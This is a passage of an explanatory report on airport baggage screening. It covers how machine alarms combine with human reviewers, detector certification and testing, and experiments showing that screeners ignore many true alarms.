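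The previous section put the cost of a miss at $3 billion and the cost of a false alarm at $5. At those costs, letting the reviewer clear alarms, instead of searching every bag with an alarm, saves 60 cents per bag screened, because it avoids 12 false alarms per 100 harmless bags. If one bag in a billion contains a bomb, the extra misses cost about 29 cents per bag when the reviewer upholds 90% of true alarms, and $1.43 when the reviewer upholds half. Before counting wages, clearing alarms therefore saves money only with the better reviewer. If one bag in 100 million contains a bomb, it loses money with either reviewer.

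### Detection in tiers

The multiplication also applies when the second stage is another machine. Cazares adds a more complex and expensive detector behind the imaginary cargo scanner described in the previous section. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a threat. The scanner flags 590 items, including 90 of the threats, and only these 590 go on to the second detector, which catches 88 of the 90 threats and clears 480 of the 500 false alarms. Together, the two stages have a hit rate of 0.88, slightly below the scanner's 0.90, but the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.2% and the PPV rises from 15% to 81%.

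Much of the rise in PPV comes from the order of the stages. One in 101 items reaching the scanner contains a threat, compared with 15% of those reaching the expensive detector. The expensive detector therefore examines far fewer harmless items that could trigger a false alarm. However, 10 of the chain's 12 missed threats are missed by the scanner and never examined again, so improving the expensive detector would not recover any of them.

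Cazares recommends tiers as a way to use a scanner that operators would otherwise distrust. She adds that if the expensive detector could examine everything at reasonable cost, the buyer might as well drop the scanner.

Even with tiered screening, the people who open flagged items would almost never find a bomb when threats are very rare. At one bomb in a billion items, the PPV of Cazares's chain would be about one in 2.3 million, some 24 times that of the scanner alone.

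### Why independence is the weak assumption

The formulas are exact only when each share applies to the right group of bags. In the example, the reviewer catches 90% of the threats that the machine flagged and 50% of those it missed. An analyst who knows only the reviewer's average hit rate over all threats, 88%, might use it for both groups. This assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, so threats the machine missed are no harder for the reviewer to catch than those it flagged.

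Some bags are hard for both the machine and the reviewer. Suppose that 80% of threat bags are easy and 20% are hard. The machine catches 99% of the easy ones and 79% of the hard ones, or 95% overall. The reviewer catches all of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 88% overall. Most of the threats the machine misses are hard, so the reviewer finds only about half of them, which is the 50% in the example. The pair misses 25 threats in 1,000, whereas multiplying the two average miss rates, 5% and 12%, would give 6.

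Shared difficulty is therefore most harmful when the reviewer is supposed to catch threats the machine has missed. In alarm-only viewing, it slightly helps the hit rate, because the threats the machine flags are easier than average and the reviewer upholds more of them. But harmless bags that the machine flags can also look suspicious to the reviewer. In the example, the reviewer flags 5.6% of harmless bags on average but upholds 20% of false alarms. Assuming independence would give a combined false-alarm rate of 0.8% instead of 3%.

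In baggage screening, some overlap is almost certain because the screener looks at images made from the same X-ray measurements that the software analysed. In *How will humans in the loop do at detecting tangerines?*, a talk that uses tangerines to represent a new threat, Merzbacher (2016) points out that the performance of a multi-level system depends on the correlation between its levels. He considers it nearly impossible to specify and measure performance from end to end, partly because the work has to start again whenever a part changes.

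Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, directly tested the effect of overlap between the information used by a person and an alarm. Participants watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. The alarm used the same information as the participant, partly different information, or entirely separate information. The more the information overlapped, the worse the participant and alarm together were at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably the more realistic condition.

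The reviewer's errors can also become linked to the machine's because the reviewer knows what the machine decided. An alarm is evidence of a threat, so a sensible reviewer needs less additional evidence to stop a bag that set one off. For the machine in the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.95/0.15, or 6.3, and the absence of an alarm divides them by 0.85/0.05, or 17. If the reviewer's own evidence were independent of the machine's, an ideal reviewer would need evidence about 108 times as strong to stop a bag without an alarm as to stop one with an alarm. The ideal difference is smaller when both judge from the same scan, because the alarm then partly repeats what the reviewer can already see.

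People usually shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), participants used an automated aid to decide whether numerical readings indicated a signal. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shifted their criterion too little and sometimes accepted the aid's answer. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), results came closest to a model in which people accept the aid's answer half the time. Under that model, a reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates would be halfway between the machine's and an unaided person's, so the pair's hit rate could never exceed the higher of the two.

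Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found in *Leaving money on the table* that people using an automated aid fell furthest below optimal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, so better machines do not necessarily solve this problem.

Because of these shifts, one cannot test a reviewer without the machine and then use those results in the formulas. With the machine, the same person will probably uphold more alarms, both true and false, and find fewer threats in bags the machine did not flag.

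### The best threshold changes when a reviewer is added

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a human operator, as in a cockpit or a power plant control room. They treated the two as noisy channels with partly correlated errors. They showed that the best threshold for the combined system differs from the one designers usually choose, which gives the monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. The combined system's performance depends strongly on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of working. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when they choose the threshold.

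Adding a reviewer can lower or raise the machine's best alarm cutoff, depending on what the reviewer may do. Under the previous section's cost-minimising rule, a machine working alone should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. With a reviewer, an alarm matters only as far as it changes the final decision. In alarm-only viewing, an alarm raises the chance of stopping a threat bag from 0 to 0.90 and a harmless bag from 0 to 0.20. The cutoff should then be 0.20/0.90, or 22%, of its original value, so the machine should raise alarms more readily. Under an automated decision with full viewing, an alarm raises the chance of stopping a threat bag from 0.50 to 1 and a harmless bag from 0.03 to 1. The cutoff should then be 0.97/0.50, or 1.94 times, its original value, because the reviewer will catch some of the threats the machine misses.

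Suppose the original setting, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, was the best one for the machine alone. In alarm-only viewing, the best machine setting has a hit rate of about 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.32. After human review, the combined hit rate is 0.89 and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.063, compared with 0.855 and 0.03 at the original setting.

This calculation leaves out the extra work of reviewing more than twice as many alarms, and it assumes the reviewer judges each alarm as before. If the extra false alarms make the reviewer more sceptical, so that they uphold less than 87% of true alarms instead of 90%, the combined hit rate will be no better than at the original setting.

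That response could justify a higher threshold instead. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), the analysis by Sorkin and Woods implies that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments gave more support to low thresholds. Student pilots watched for aircraft on a collision course while doing a tracking task. One version of the alarm made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events, and the other made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the version that gave more false alarms, yet their accuracy and tracking were better with it. However, about half of the aircraft were on a collision course and most of the alarms were true, so a screener who almost never sees a true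 alarm may react differently.

### Sending only uncertain bags to people

A machine that produces a score can use two thresholds instead of one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes such a scheme for classifiers in general. The system rejects cases with scores below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a person. The method searches for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within a limit on how many cases people can review.

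If both kinds of error are equally bad, the value of reviewing a case with probability P of being positive is the smaller of P and 1 − P. This value is highest at P = 0.5, so people should review the cases closest to 50%. In simulations with 10,000 cases, the gains were large at first and then levelled off. Muric and Minton also applied the method to software that decides whether two database records describe the same thing. They estimated that reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs was enough for very good results. They had no correct answers to check this estimate against, and it relies on the software's probabilities being accurate.

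For explosives detection, the middle band would be at much lower probabilities. Muric and Minton leave unequal error costs to future work, but adding them is simple. With unequal costs, the value of a perfect review is the smaller of P × C<sub>miss</sub> and (1 − P) × C<sub>FA</sub>, which is highest at the previous section's break-even probability of one in 600 million. The bags to review are those near the machine's ordinary alarm threshold, and nearly all of them are harmless.

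Muric and Minton also assume that reviewers never make mistakes. The reviewer in the example does, upholding 90% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. At 50 cents per review, review is worth the cost only for bags whose probability of containing explosives is between about one in 1.8 billion and one in 86 million. Bags below that range should go straight to the aircraft, and bags above it should go straight to a search without image review. A less accurate reviewer should review fewer bags. If the reviewer upholds only half of true alarms, the range shrinks to between one in 1 billion and one in 430 million.

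Such a scheme would use on-screen alarm resolution for doubtful alarms and an automated decision for strong ones. The machine would need to report a reliable score as well as an alarm. The reviewer would mostly see bags with ambiguous scores, and if those bags are also hard for people to judge, the reviewer's accuracy will be lower than in tests on ordinary alarms.

### Reviewer capacity

Reviewers can check only a limited number of images. At 1,000 harmless bags an hour, the machine in the example raises 150 false alarms an hour. Suppose reviewers have time for only half of all alarms, chosen at random. If the rest go to a second search, the combined hit rate is 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5), or 0.90, and the false-alarm rate is 0.09. If staff release the rest to keep the line moving, the hit rate falls to 0.43. The rule for alarms that no one has time to review can therefore matter more than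 the reviewer's skill.

Aljumaily and colleagues use the safer rule, in which the system acts on every alarm that nobody reviews. Their simulated analysts uphold 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. When analysts review 12% of alarms, the detection rate is 0.971 and the false-alarm rate is 0.126. Reviewing all alarms cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.007 but also lowers the detection rate to 0.885.

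They conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all. Their formulas do not support this, because both rates fall in a straight line as the share of reviewed alarms rises. For any fixed costs, the best choice is therefore to review either nothing or as much as capacity allows. An intermediate optimum requires something the model leaves out, such as analysts reviewing the most doubtful alarms first or becoming less accurate as they get busier.

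Hyun, Faied and colleagues (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding*, include the effect of workload. Their machine sorts cases into "true", "false" and "unknown", and a person decides the unknown ones. If W is the share of cases sent to the person and a is the person's peak accuracy, then

accuracy = 0.5 + (4a − 2) × W × (1 − W)

If the person's peak accuracy is 90%, their accuracy is 64% when they get a tenth of the cases, 90% when they get half, and 50% when they get all of them. Widening the middle band therefore changes both how many cases people see and how well they judge them. In the numerical examples, the person and machine together made no more errors than the machine alone. But Hyun and colleagues did not test the model on people, and its assumption that a reviewer with almost nothing to do can only guess seems too pessimistic. A real reviewer's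 workload also depends on the number of bags per hour and the number of colleagues, which W does not measure.

The search room has limited capacity. Merzbacher warns that extra alarms can overload the whole system and make it perform worse, and that an alarm is useless if a later stage dismisses it. In the example, alarm-only viewing leads to 30 searches per 1,000 harmless bags, and fully automatic screening leads to 150. If the search room could handle only 30, the machine alone would need a higher threshold and would catch 79% of threats, compared with 85.5% for alarm-only viewing. If it could handle 100, the machine alone would catch 92%, while alarm-only viewing could not exceed 90% at any threshold because the reviewer clears a tenth of the true alarms. The two arrangements catch about the same share of threats at 75 searches per 1,000 harmless bags, so each increase in search capacity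 beyond that strengthens the case for removing the reviewer's power to clear alarms.

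## Tests of detection algorithms without people

The formulas for combining a machine with a reviewer start from the machine's own hit rate and false-alarm rate. These rates come from tests in which the software judges bags whose contents are known and no screener takes part. Governments run such tests before airports can use a scanner, and they keep most of the results secret. Academic researchers publish their results, but they usually test for guns and knives instead of explosives.

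### How a scanner passes certification

In the United States, the Transportation Security Laboratory in Atlantic City, New Jersey, checks new scanners against a classified TSA standard. The standard specifies the make-up of each explosive, the smallest amount the scanner must detect, the required hit rate and the limit on false alarms, according to *Aviation Security* (Sherman, 2023), a statement to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Laboratories test with live explosives or with harmless simulants, which look like explosives in an X-ray scan.

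In the procedure that Martz and Crawford described in 2009, the laboratory kept two fixed sets of bags, one with a single threat in each bag and one with no threats. Testers ran the threat bags through the scanner and counted alarms to get a hit rate for each category of explosive. They used the harmless bags to measure the false-alarm rate and the scanning speed, which had to reach 450 bags an hour. The test scored only the machine's yes-or-no decisions, so a scanner could pass even if its images did not help a screener resolve alarms.

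Using the same bags for every manufacturer makes the results comparable. But because the laboratory has to preserve the bags, they contain nothing fragile, perishable or valuable, and real luggage often does. A manufacturer that fails and is tested again could also end up tuning its software to those bags.

The number of test bags matters too. If a scanner detects 90 of 100 threats in one category, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 82% to 95%, even if those threats are a perfect sample of real ones. With 900 hits in 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%.

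Certification tests one example of a machine, and airports then install hundreds of copies. The laboratory never lets its test bags leave the building, so manufacturers and airports have to use other tests, one at the factory and another after installation, to show that each copy matches the original. Martz and Crawford note that a committee reviewing the subject had heard no evidence that hit rates at airports match those in certification.

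### European standards for cabin baggage

In Europe, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities, coordinates the testing and publishes a list of equipment that has passed. The July 2026 list from ECAC (2026) sorts explosives detection systems for cabin baggage into three standards, according to what passengers may leave in their bags:

| Standard | Laptops and other large electrical items | Liquids, aerosols and gels |
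|---|---|---|
| C1 | Passengers take them out | Passengers take them out |
| C2 | May stay in the bag | Passengers take them out |
| C3 | May stay in the bag | May stay in the bag |

A fuller bag is harder to analyse, so C3 is probably harder for the software to meet than C1, even if both require the same hit rates. Outsiders cannot check this because ECAC publishes neither the required nor the measured rates.

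Each approval applies to one configuration of scanner, detection software version, tray and operating procedure. The ConneCT, a CT scanner made by Analogic, has eleven entries on the list, five at C2 and six at C3, most of them with different software versions. The alarm threshold is part of the software, so a new version can change what the scanner detects even if the hardware stays the same. Manufacturers may change a configuration without a new entry if ECAC's managers agree that the change does not affect detection. ECAC warns that it has not tested these configurations for hold baggage.

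APID software has its own list and its own three standards. On 28 July 2026 the list from ECAC (2026) had two entries, both at Standard 1. One, first listed in January 2026, was SeeTrue's software for CT scanners made by Analogic and Rapiscan. The other, first listed in April, was Smiths Detection's software for its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX scanner. SeeTrue does not make scanners, and its evaluation needed the consent and support of the scanner manufacturer.

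No product had reached Standard 2 or 3. The list shows that the two products passed, but it does not define the standards or give detection rates, so readers cannot tell how many guns or knives the products miss. Whether an airport with such software may stop viewing images is a separate legal question.

### Why machines raise false alarms at airports

Detectors can raise many more false alarms at airports than in certification. According to the National Academies' *Introduction* to a 2013 study of CT screening, the TSA knew this when it installed the machines, but gave priority to scanning every checked bag. The agency estimated that each percentage point of false alarms cost the government millions of dollars a year. Assuming $5 per false alarm, as in the earlier examples, gives a similar figure of about $26 million a year at the TSA's pre-pandemic volume.

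The National Research Council was asked to find ways to reduce false alarms without missing more threats. Its committee found that some false alarms occur because harmless items actually match the criteria for explosives, but it also identified other causes. The software may merge several objects into one that seems to match, and errors in reconstructing the image can distort the measurements. If a screener then also mistakes the harmless object for a threat, the false alarm leads to an unnecessary search.

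The committee could not work out how much each cause contributed. The machines recorded data on alarms, but nobody collected or analysed it comprehensively. Even the share of bags that became exceptions, such as those the conveyor lost, was not readily available. The committee also could not separate alarms caused by faulty hardware or poor image reconstruction from those caused by the recognition software.

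The missing figures make it hard to predict what a better algorithm would achieve. Suppose that 1,000 harmless bags an hour reach a scanner, 3% become exceptions, and the machine raises a false alarm on 15% of the rest. If screeners clear 80% of those alarms, the search room receives 30 exceptions and about 29 unresolved alarms an hour. An algorithm that raised no false alarms would cut the number of searches by about half. If only 1% of bags became exceptions, it would cut searches by about three-quarters.

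In the National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage*, committee member John Garrick proposed a way to fill the gap. His method, quantitative risk assessment, came from industries such as nuclear power. An analyst first draws an event tree, which shows every route a bag can take from the scanner to the aircraft or the bomb squad. The analyst then multiplies the number of bags by the fraction that takes each branch to estimate how many follow each route, with a range for uncertainty. A second diagram, a fault tree, traces a false alarm back to the component, software or human decision that caused it. Garrick thought the main benefit might be learning which data to collect. He wanted to extend the method to bags with bombs, to allow a fair comparison between changes that reduce false alarms and changes that increase hits. He acknowledged,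 however, that there was hardly any data on real bombs.

### Scanning the same bag several times

The committee's most precisely worked-out proposal needs no new detector. In the National Research Council's *Alternative Approaches for the Reduction of False Alarms* (2013), it suggested scanning each bag several times and sending it to a search only if enough of the scans raise an alarm. If the chance of an alarm on one scan is p and the scans are independent, the chance of at least q alarms in N scans is

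P = Σ C(N, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>N − k</sup>, summed from k = q to k = N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans out of N. For a threat bag, p is the machine's hit rate, and for a harmless bag it is the false-alarm rate. The committee took these to be 90% and 20%, which happens to be one of the settings available to the hypothetical detector with a d' of 2.12 in the earlier examples. Some of its results were as follows:

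| Number of scans | Alarms needed for a search | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 3 | 2 | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 91.9% | 0.7% |

Requiring three alarms in five scans reduces both missed threats and false alarms, as if d' had risen from 2.12 to about 4. It also takes more time and equipment, because a scanner that handles 450 bags an hour would handle only 90 if it scanned each bag five times. Requiring two alarms out of two takes far fewer scans, since only bags that set off an alarm on the first scan need a second. But the second scan works like a reviewer who can only clear alarms, and the hit rate falls from 90% to 81%.

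The improvement depends on the scans being independent. The committee thought this reasonable because a bag shifts on the conveyor between scans, and it suggested using several machines with slightly different settings to make the scans more independent. Moving the bag may correct a measurement error, but a harmless object whose density really matches that of an explosive will set off the alarm every time.

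Suppose that 10% of harmless bags always raise an alarm and 5% of threat bags never do, while results for the other bags are independent from scan to scan. One scan would still have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If three alarms were required in five scans, the hit rate would be 94.9% instead of 99.1%, and the false-alarm rate would be 11% instead of 5.8%. Repeated scanning would still help, but it would miss about six times as many threats as the committee's figures imply. An airport could find the true values by running ordinary luggage through a scanner repeatedly and recording how often the decision changes.

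Other proposals would give the system new information about the bag. Mass spectrometry identifies chemicals by the masses of their charged fragments, and the committee thought that newer, smaller instruments could improve the trace tests in the search room. X-ray diffraction measures how atoms are arranged in a material, which identifies it more specifically than density does. Manufacturers already sold diffraction scanners, but in 2009 Martz and Crawford had judged the certified ones too slow for airports. The committee also suggested using information about passengers or from elsewhere in the airport to decide which bags should get a more sensitive scan. This follows the decision rule for groups with different prevalence and, like that rule, works only if the information is good.

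The National Academies' *Incentivizing Research and Development to Decrease False Alarms in an Airport Setting* also calls for the TSA to change its contracts, arguing that a different structure could lead to advances in technology. There is a good case for this, because a certification limit gives manufacturers little reason to reduce false alarms once they are below the permitted rate. A contract that paid for fewer false alarms would also have to keep the hit rate from falling, or a manufacturer could earn the payment by raising the alarm threshold and missing more threats.

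### What public research measures

Most published tests from outside government use guns and knives, which researchers can buy or borrow, because explosives are dangerous and the standards for detecting them are secret. The results do not transfer easily to explosives, because image-recognition software can learn the shape of a gun, but an EDS identifies explosives mainly by their material properties.

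An early TSA-funded example is *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019). Researchers from Duke University and the scanner manufacturer Rapiscan trained software to find firearms, sharp objects, blunt weapons and containers of liquid in cabin bags. Deep-learning work had started with an easier task, in which people cut the relevant region out of the X-ray image and the software only had to name the object. The new software also had to locate the object. The researchers built it into a working scanner, where it ran alongside the existing explosives detection, which they left unchanged.

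The team packed bags with clothes, electronics and other ordinary goods, added threats, and scanned each bag from two directions. This took more than 400 hours and produced 13,786 images. They used 70% of the images for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They compared four detection models. The fastest took 0.04 seconds per scan and was the least accurate, while the most accurate took 0.8 seconds. They recommended one in between, which took 0.25 seconds.

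The team measured accuracy by average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every threshold. A perfect score is 1. In this field, precision means the PPV of the software's detections, and recall means the hit rate. The recommended model scored 0.95 for firearms and 0.79 for sharp objects when the team judged each view separately. When they counted a threat as found if the software had marked it in either view, the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.94.

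### Why average precision is not a miss rate

Average precision summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but an airport uses only one, so a score of 0.95 for firearms does not mean that the software misses 5% of guns. Two detectors with the same score can differ in how many guns they are able to find. A detector that finds 95% of guns without a false alarm, but cannot find the rest at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.95. A detector that can find every gun, with a precision of 95% at every level of recall, has the same score.

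Like PPV, average precision depends on how many of the test images contain threats. Suppose a detector finds 95% of guns and makes five false detections per 100 bags. Its miss rate is 5% however many bags contain guns, but its precision is 95% if every bag contains one gun and only 1.9% if one bag in 1,000 does.

Every image that Liang and colleagues counted in their dataset belongs to one of the four threat categories. Threats are far rarer at real checkpoints. The team cites 4,239 firearms found in US carry-on bags in 2018, when the TSA screened about 813 million passengers, or about one firearm for every 190,000 passengers. This count excludes guns that officers missed, but no plausible correction would bring the rate close to the dataset's. Without a large set of ordinary harmless bags, one cannot calculate how many passengers the software would delay, and therefore cannot say which threshold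 would be practical for an airport.

The scoring rules do not match the job either. A detection counts as correct only if the software's box overlaps sufficiently with the one a person drew around the object. In one test image, the software marked a whole hammer correctly and then marked the hammer's head separately, which counted as a false alarm. An officer would have searched the bag in either case, so here the score makes the software look worse than it is.

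Other features of the test probably make the software's results look better. The team used only 62 firearms, some of them in pieces, for 3,480 images, or about 56 per gun. They also reused bags, changing only some of the contents between scans. They kept the two views of each scan together when they divided the data, but they don't mention keeping images of the same gun from appearing in both the training and test sets. The software may therefore have recognised particular guns from the training images.

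A test of the operational miss rate would fix one threshold, use threats the developers had never seen, and score each bag as a whole. Measuring false alarms would also require a separate sample of ordinary luggage. Certification tests come closer to this than the academic benchmarks do. The TSA also tested the prototypes itself, and Liang and colleagues call the results promising but give no figures.

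### When approved equipment gets worse

Certification tests measure how well a scanner performs when it is new. In 2015 and 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security tested explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in use at airports and found that some no longer met the detection requirements. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and told the GAO that they had since tightened their controls.

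Routine checks at airports were not designed to find such problems. Sherman writes that officers calibrate an EDS by scanning a test kit with items of different densities and checking that they appear correctly on the screen. This shows that the machine basically works, but a machine whose detection has deteriorated can still pass.

The evidence of deterioration comes from trace detectors and liquid scanners, which are much smaller and simpler than CT machines. It does not show how often or how much baggage scanners lose detection ability, largely because nobody had been measuring this. Officers cannot test with live explosives in an airport, and moving a large installed scanner to a laboratory is impractical.

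One alternative is to measure image quality, for which a US national standard has existed since 2011. If the images become less accurate, the software's measurements of density will too. Because the test shows only whether the images have changed, the TSA also has to establish, from laboratory tests with live explosives, how far image quality can fall before detection suffers.

In 2019 the GAO recommended that the TSA develop regular checks on detection and that it carry them out. In 2020 the TSA introduced a review within 6 to 12 months of a new technology's first use, followed by periodic reviews. By May 2023 it had reported on two initial reviews and one periodic review. The TSA had used the image-quality standard for checked-baggage scanners, which Sherman called notable progress. But the GAO still had doubts about the test data and found no specific plans for measuring the detection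 performance of CT scanners. Both recommendations remained open in October 2023.

New software can also change performance substantially. In June 2023 the TSA finished updating the algorithm in its body scanners at about 340 airports. In preliminary results from 20 airports, 25–27% of passengers received a pat-down, compared with 52% in an assessment the year before. Not every pat-down follows a false alarm, and the two assessments may have covered different passengers, but a drop this large suggests that the new software raised far fewer alarms. The TSA had also expected the update to increase detection, but Sherman's statement includes no detection results, so we can't tell whether the scanners improved or merely became less sensitive.

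### The return of liquid limits in Europe

European airports bought C3 scanners partly so that passengers could leave liquids in their bags and carry larger containers. In 2024, the European Union brought back the limit of 100 ml per container for scanners that already had C3 approval. The scanners kept that approval, and passengers could still leave liquids in their bags.

ECAC applies the 100 ml limit to equipment that it first approved before 1 August 2024. In its July 2026 list, 40 of the 41 entries at C3 carry this restriction. The exception is a version of Smiths Detection's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, listed on 25 July 2025, which may screen containers of up to two litres. ECAC approved it through an exceptional procedure that accepted test methods and results from outside its own programme. Older software versions for the same scanner are still restricted, so an airport that owns one may still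 have to enforce the 100 ml limit.

Newer software does not always remove the restriction. In May 2026, ECAC listed a new configuration of Leidos's ClearScan HS scanner with the same 100 ml limit, apparently because ECAC had first approved that model in 2020. ECAC does not explain why it considered the earlier tests insufficient for larger containers, and it publishes no detection rates for either size. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the older scanners missed too many threats in large containers or nobody had tested them thoroughly enough to know.

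## Experiments on screeners who may overrule an alarm

In the probability models, when screeners may clear alarms, the system's hit rate depends heavily on the share of true alarms they uphold. Researchers have measured this share by showing professional screeners X-ray images with known contents and marking alarms on some of the images.

### Clearing alarms or searching every alarmed bag

Two experiments in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) tested screeners from two international airports under three arrangements: no explosives detection, on-screen alarm resolution, and an automated decision. The automated decision led to the best detection but slightly raised the whole system's false-alarm rate, to a level the researchers thought airports could manage.

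The machine helped experienced and new screeners differently. The images contained two kinds of explosive target, one much harder for people to recognise than the other. Experienced screeners already found the easier kind without help, so the machine improved only their detection of the harder kind. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially on both. But the screeners at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with automated aids, so experience may not fully explain the results.

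The simulated machine in these experiments used a single view of each bag, and screeners who could clear its alarms ignored many true alarms on harder targets. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), aviation authorities then wanted to know whether the same would happen with the multi-view machines more common in airports. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger addressed this question in a 2020 study.

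### Three machines and 122 screeners

The 122 participants, all professional airport screeners, searched simulated cabin bags for guns, knives and the same two kinds of explosive target. They saw each bag from two angles. Red frames marked the areas where the simulated machine had found signs of explosives, and the screener decided whether the bag needed a second search.

The researchers compared three machines. The first had the hit and false-alarm rates of typical multi-view equipment. The second had a higher threshold, so it gave fewer false alarms but missed more threats. The third represented a policy of switching the typical machine on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

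| Simulated machine | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | PPV | Accuracy | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 81% | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 92% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 88% | 32% |

The d' values follow from the hit and false-alarm rates. The accuracy figures assume that 9% of the images contained explosives, which is roughly what the PPVs imply.

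On the harder targets, the typical machine and the higher-threshold machine both helped screeners a great deal, and the part-time machine helped less. These differences match the machines' d' values but not their accuracy. The typical machine was the least accurate of the three because it gave so many false alarms, yet screeners detected more targets with it than with the part-time machine.

The choice of machine mattered little for the easier targets. Screeners caught 79% to 88% of them in every condition, even though the part-time machine alone would have caught only 21%. They were more confident in these decisions, and CASRA suggests that confident screeners rely more on their own judgement than on the machine.

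Screeners were unsure about harder targets, and they ignored about half of the typical machine's true alarms on them. By the combination formula, the alarms they accepted contributed 0.86 × 0.5, or 43 percentage points, to the hit rate. Even if screeners had found every target that the machine missed, the hit rate would have been about 57%, compared with 86% if nobody could clear the machine's alarms.

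In return, the screeners spared many harmless bags a search. They cleared most of the typical machine's false alarms. The whole system's false-alarm rate was about the same with each of the three machines, and only slightly higher than with no machine. The screeners also upheld true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random.

### Why screeners ignored true alarms

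People who have seen many false alarms become less willing to act on the next alarm, even when it is true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

Across the three machines, screeners' compliance with alarms rose and fell with PPV. The hit rate does not seem to explain the differences, since screeners acted on about the same share of alarms from the typical machine as from the part-time machine, which had a hit rate only a quarter as high. The false-alarm rate doesn't explain them either. It was 5% for both the higher-threshold machine and the part-time machine, but screeners acted on 48% of the higher-threshold machine's alarms and 32% of the part-time machine's.

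It is natural for a screener to respond to PPV, because when a red frame appears, it helps to know how often such frames have been right. The false-alarm rate, by contrast, is a share of all harmless bags, most of which raise no alarm and give the screener no reason to think about the machine.

A screener who wants to make as few errors as possible can reasonably treat alarms with some scepticism. At a PPV of 0.3, the odds that an alarmed bag contains a threat are 3 to 7. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the screener should clear the bag unless the evidence in the image favours a threat by more than 7 to 3. At a PPV of 0.5, any evidence of a threat would justify a search.

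In aviation security, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that, in the earlier example, a search was justified whenever the probability of a bomb exceeded one in 600 million. By that standard, a screener facing an alarm with a 30% chance of being true should clear it only if the image almost completely rules out a bomb. The cry-wolf effect may therefore come partly from screeners trying to be right as often as possible, which a test that marks each answer right or wrong may encourage.

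The match between compliance and PPV resembles probability matching, in which people act on alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be true. It is weaker evidence of this habit than it appears, because a perfect screener, who upheld every true alarm and cleared every false one, would also act on 30% of alarms at a PPV of 0.3 and on 50% at a PPV of 0.5.

The group's later experiments counted true and false alarms together when measuring compliance, so compliance could also rise when a larger share of alarms was true, even if screeners behaved the same way. For example, a screener who always upholds 60% of true alarms and 15% of false ones would have an overall compliance of 28.5% at a PPV of 0.3 and 37.5% at a PPV of 0.5. This could account for around half of the observed rise from 28% to 48%. The clearest sign of the cry-wolf effect is that screeners ignored half of the true alarms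 on harder targets.

### Bombs built into electronic devices

In a 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested whether harder images make the effect worse. Many airports must decide whether passengers should leave laptops and other electronics in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the X-ray image more crowded. Airports must also choose between on-screen alarm resolution and an automated decision, which makes four possible procedures. The experiment tested the two procedures with on-screen alarm resolution, along with a group that worked without automated detection.

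The researchers analysed results from 98 screeners at one international airport, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. The first group saw the devices in separate trays without help from a machine. The second saw them in separate trays with the machine's alarms, and the third saw them inside bags, also with alarms. Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained bombs, and another 32 contained guns or knives.

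The simulated machine had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. It raised an alarm on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 images without one, which gives a PPV of 0.26. The researchers told the screeners the hit and false-alarm rates in advance and let them practise on 56 images with feedback.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms upheld | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms upheld | 13% | 8% |
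| Bombs caught by screener and machine together | about 50% | about 40% |
| Bombs caught by the machine alone | 75% | 75% |

When the devices were in trays, screeners caught more bombs with the machine than without it, but their false-alarm rate nearly doubled. When the devices were in bags, the detection and false-alarm rates both fell again. No group searched full bags without the machine, so it is unclear how much the machine helped there.

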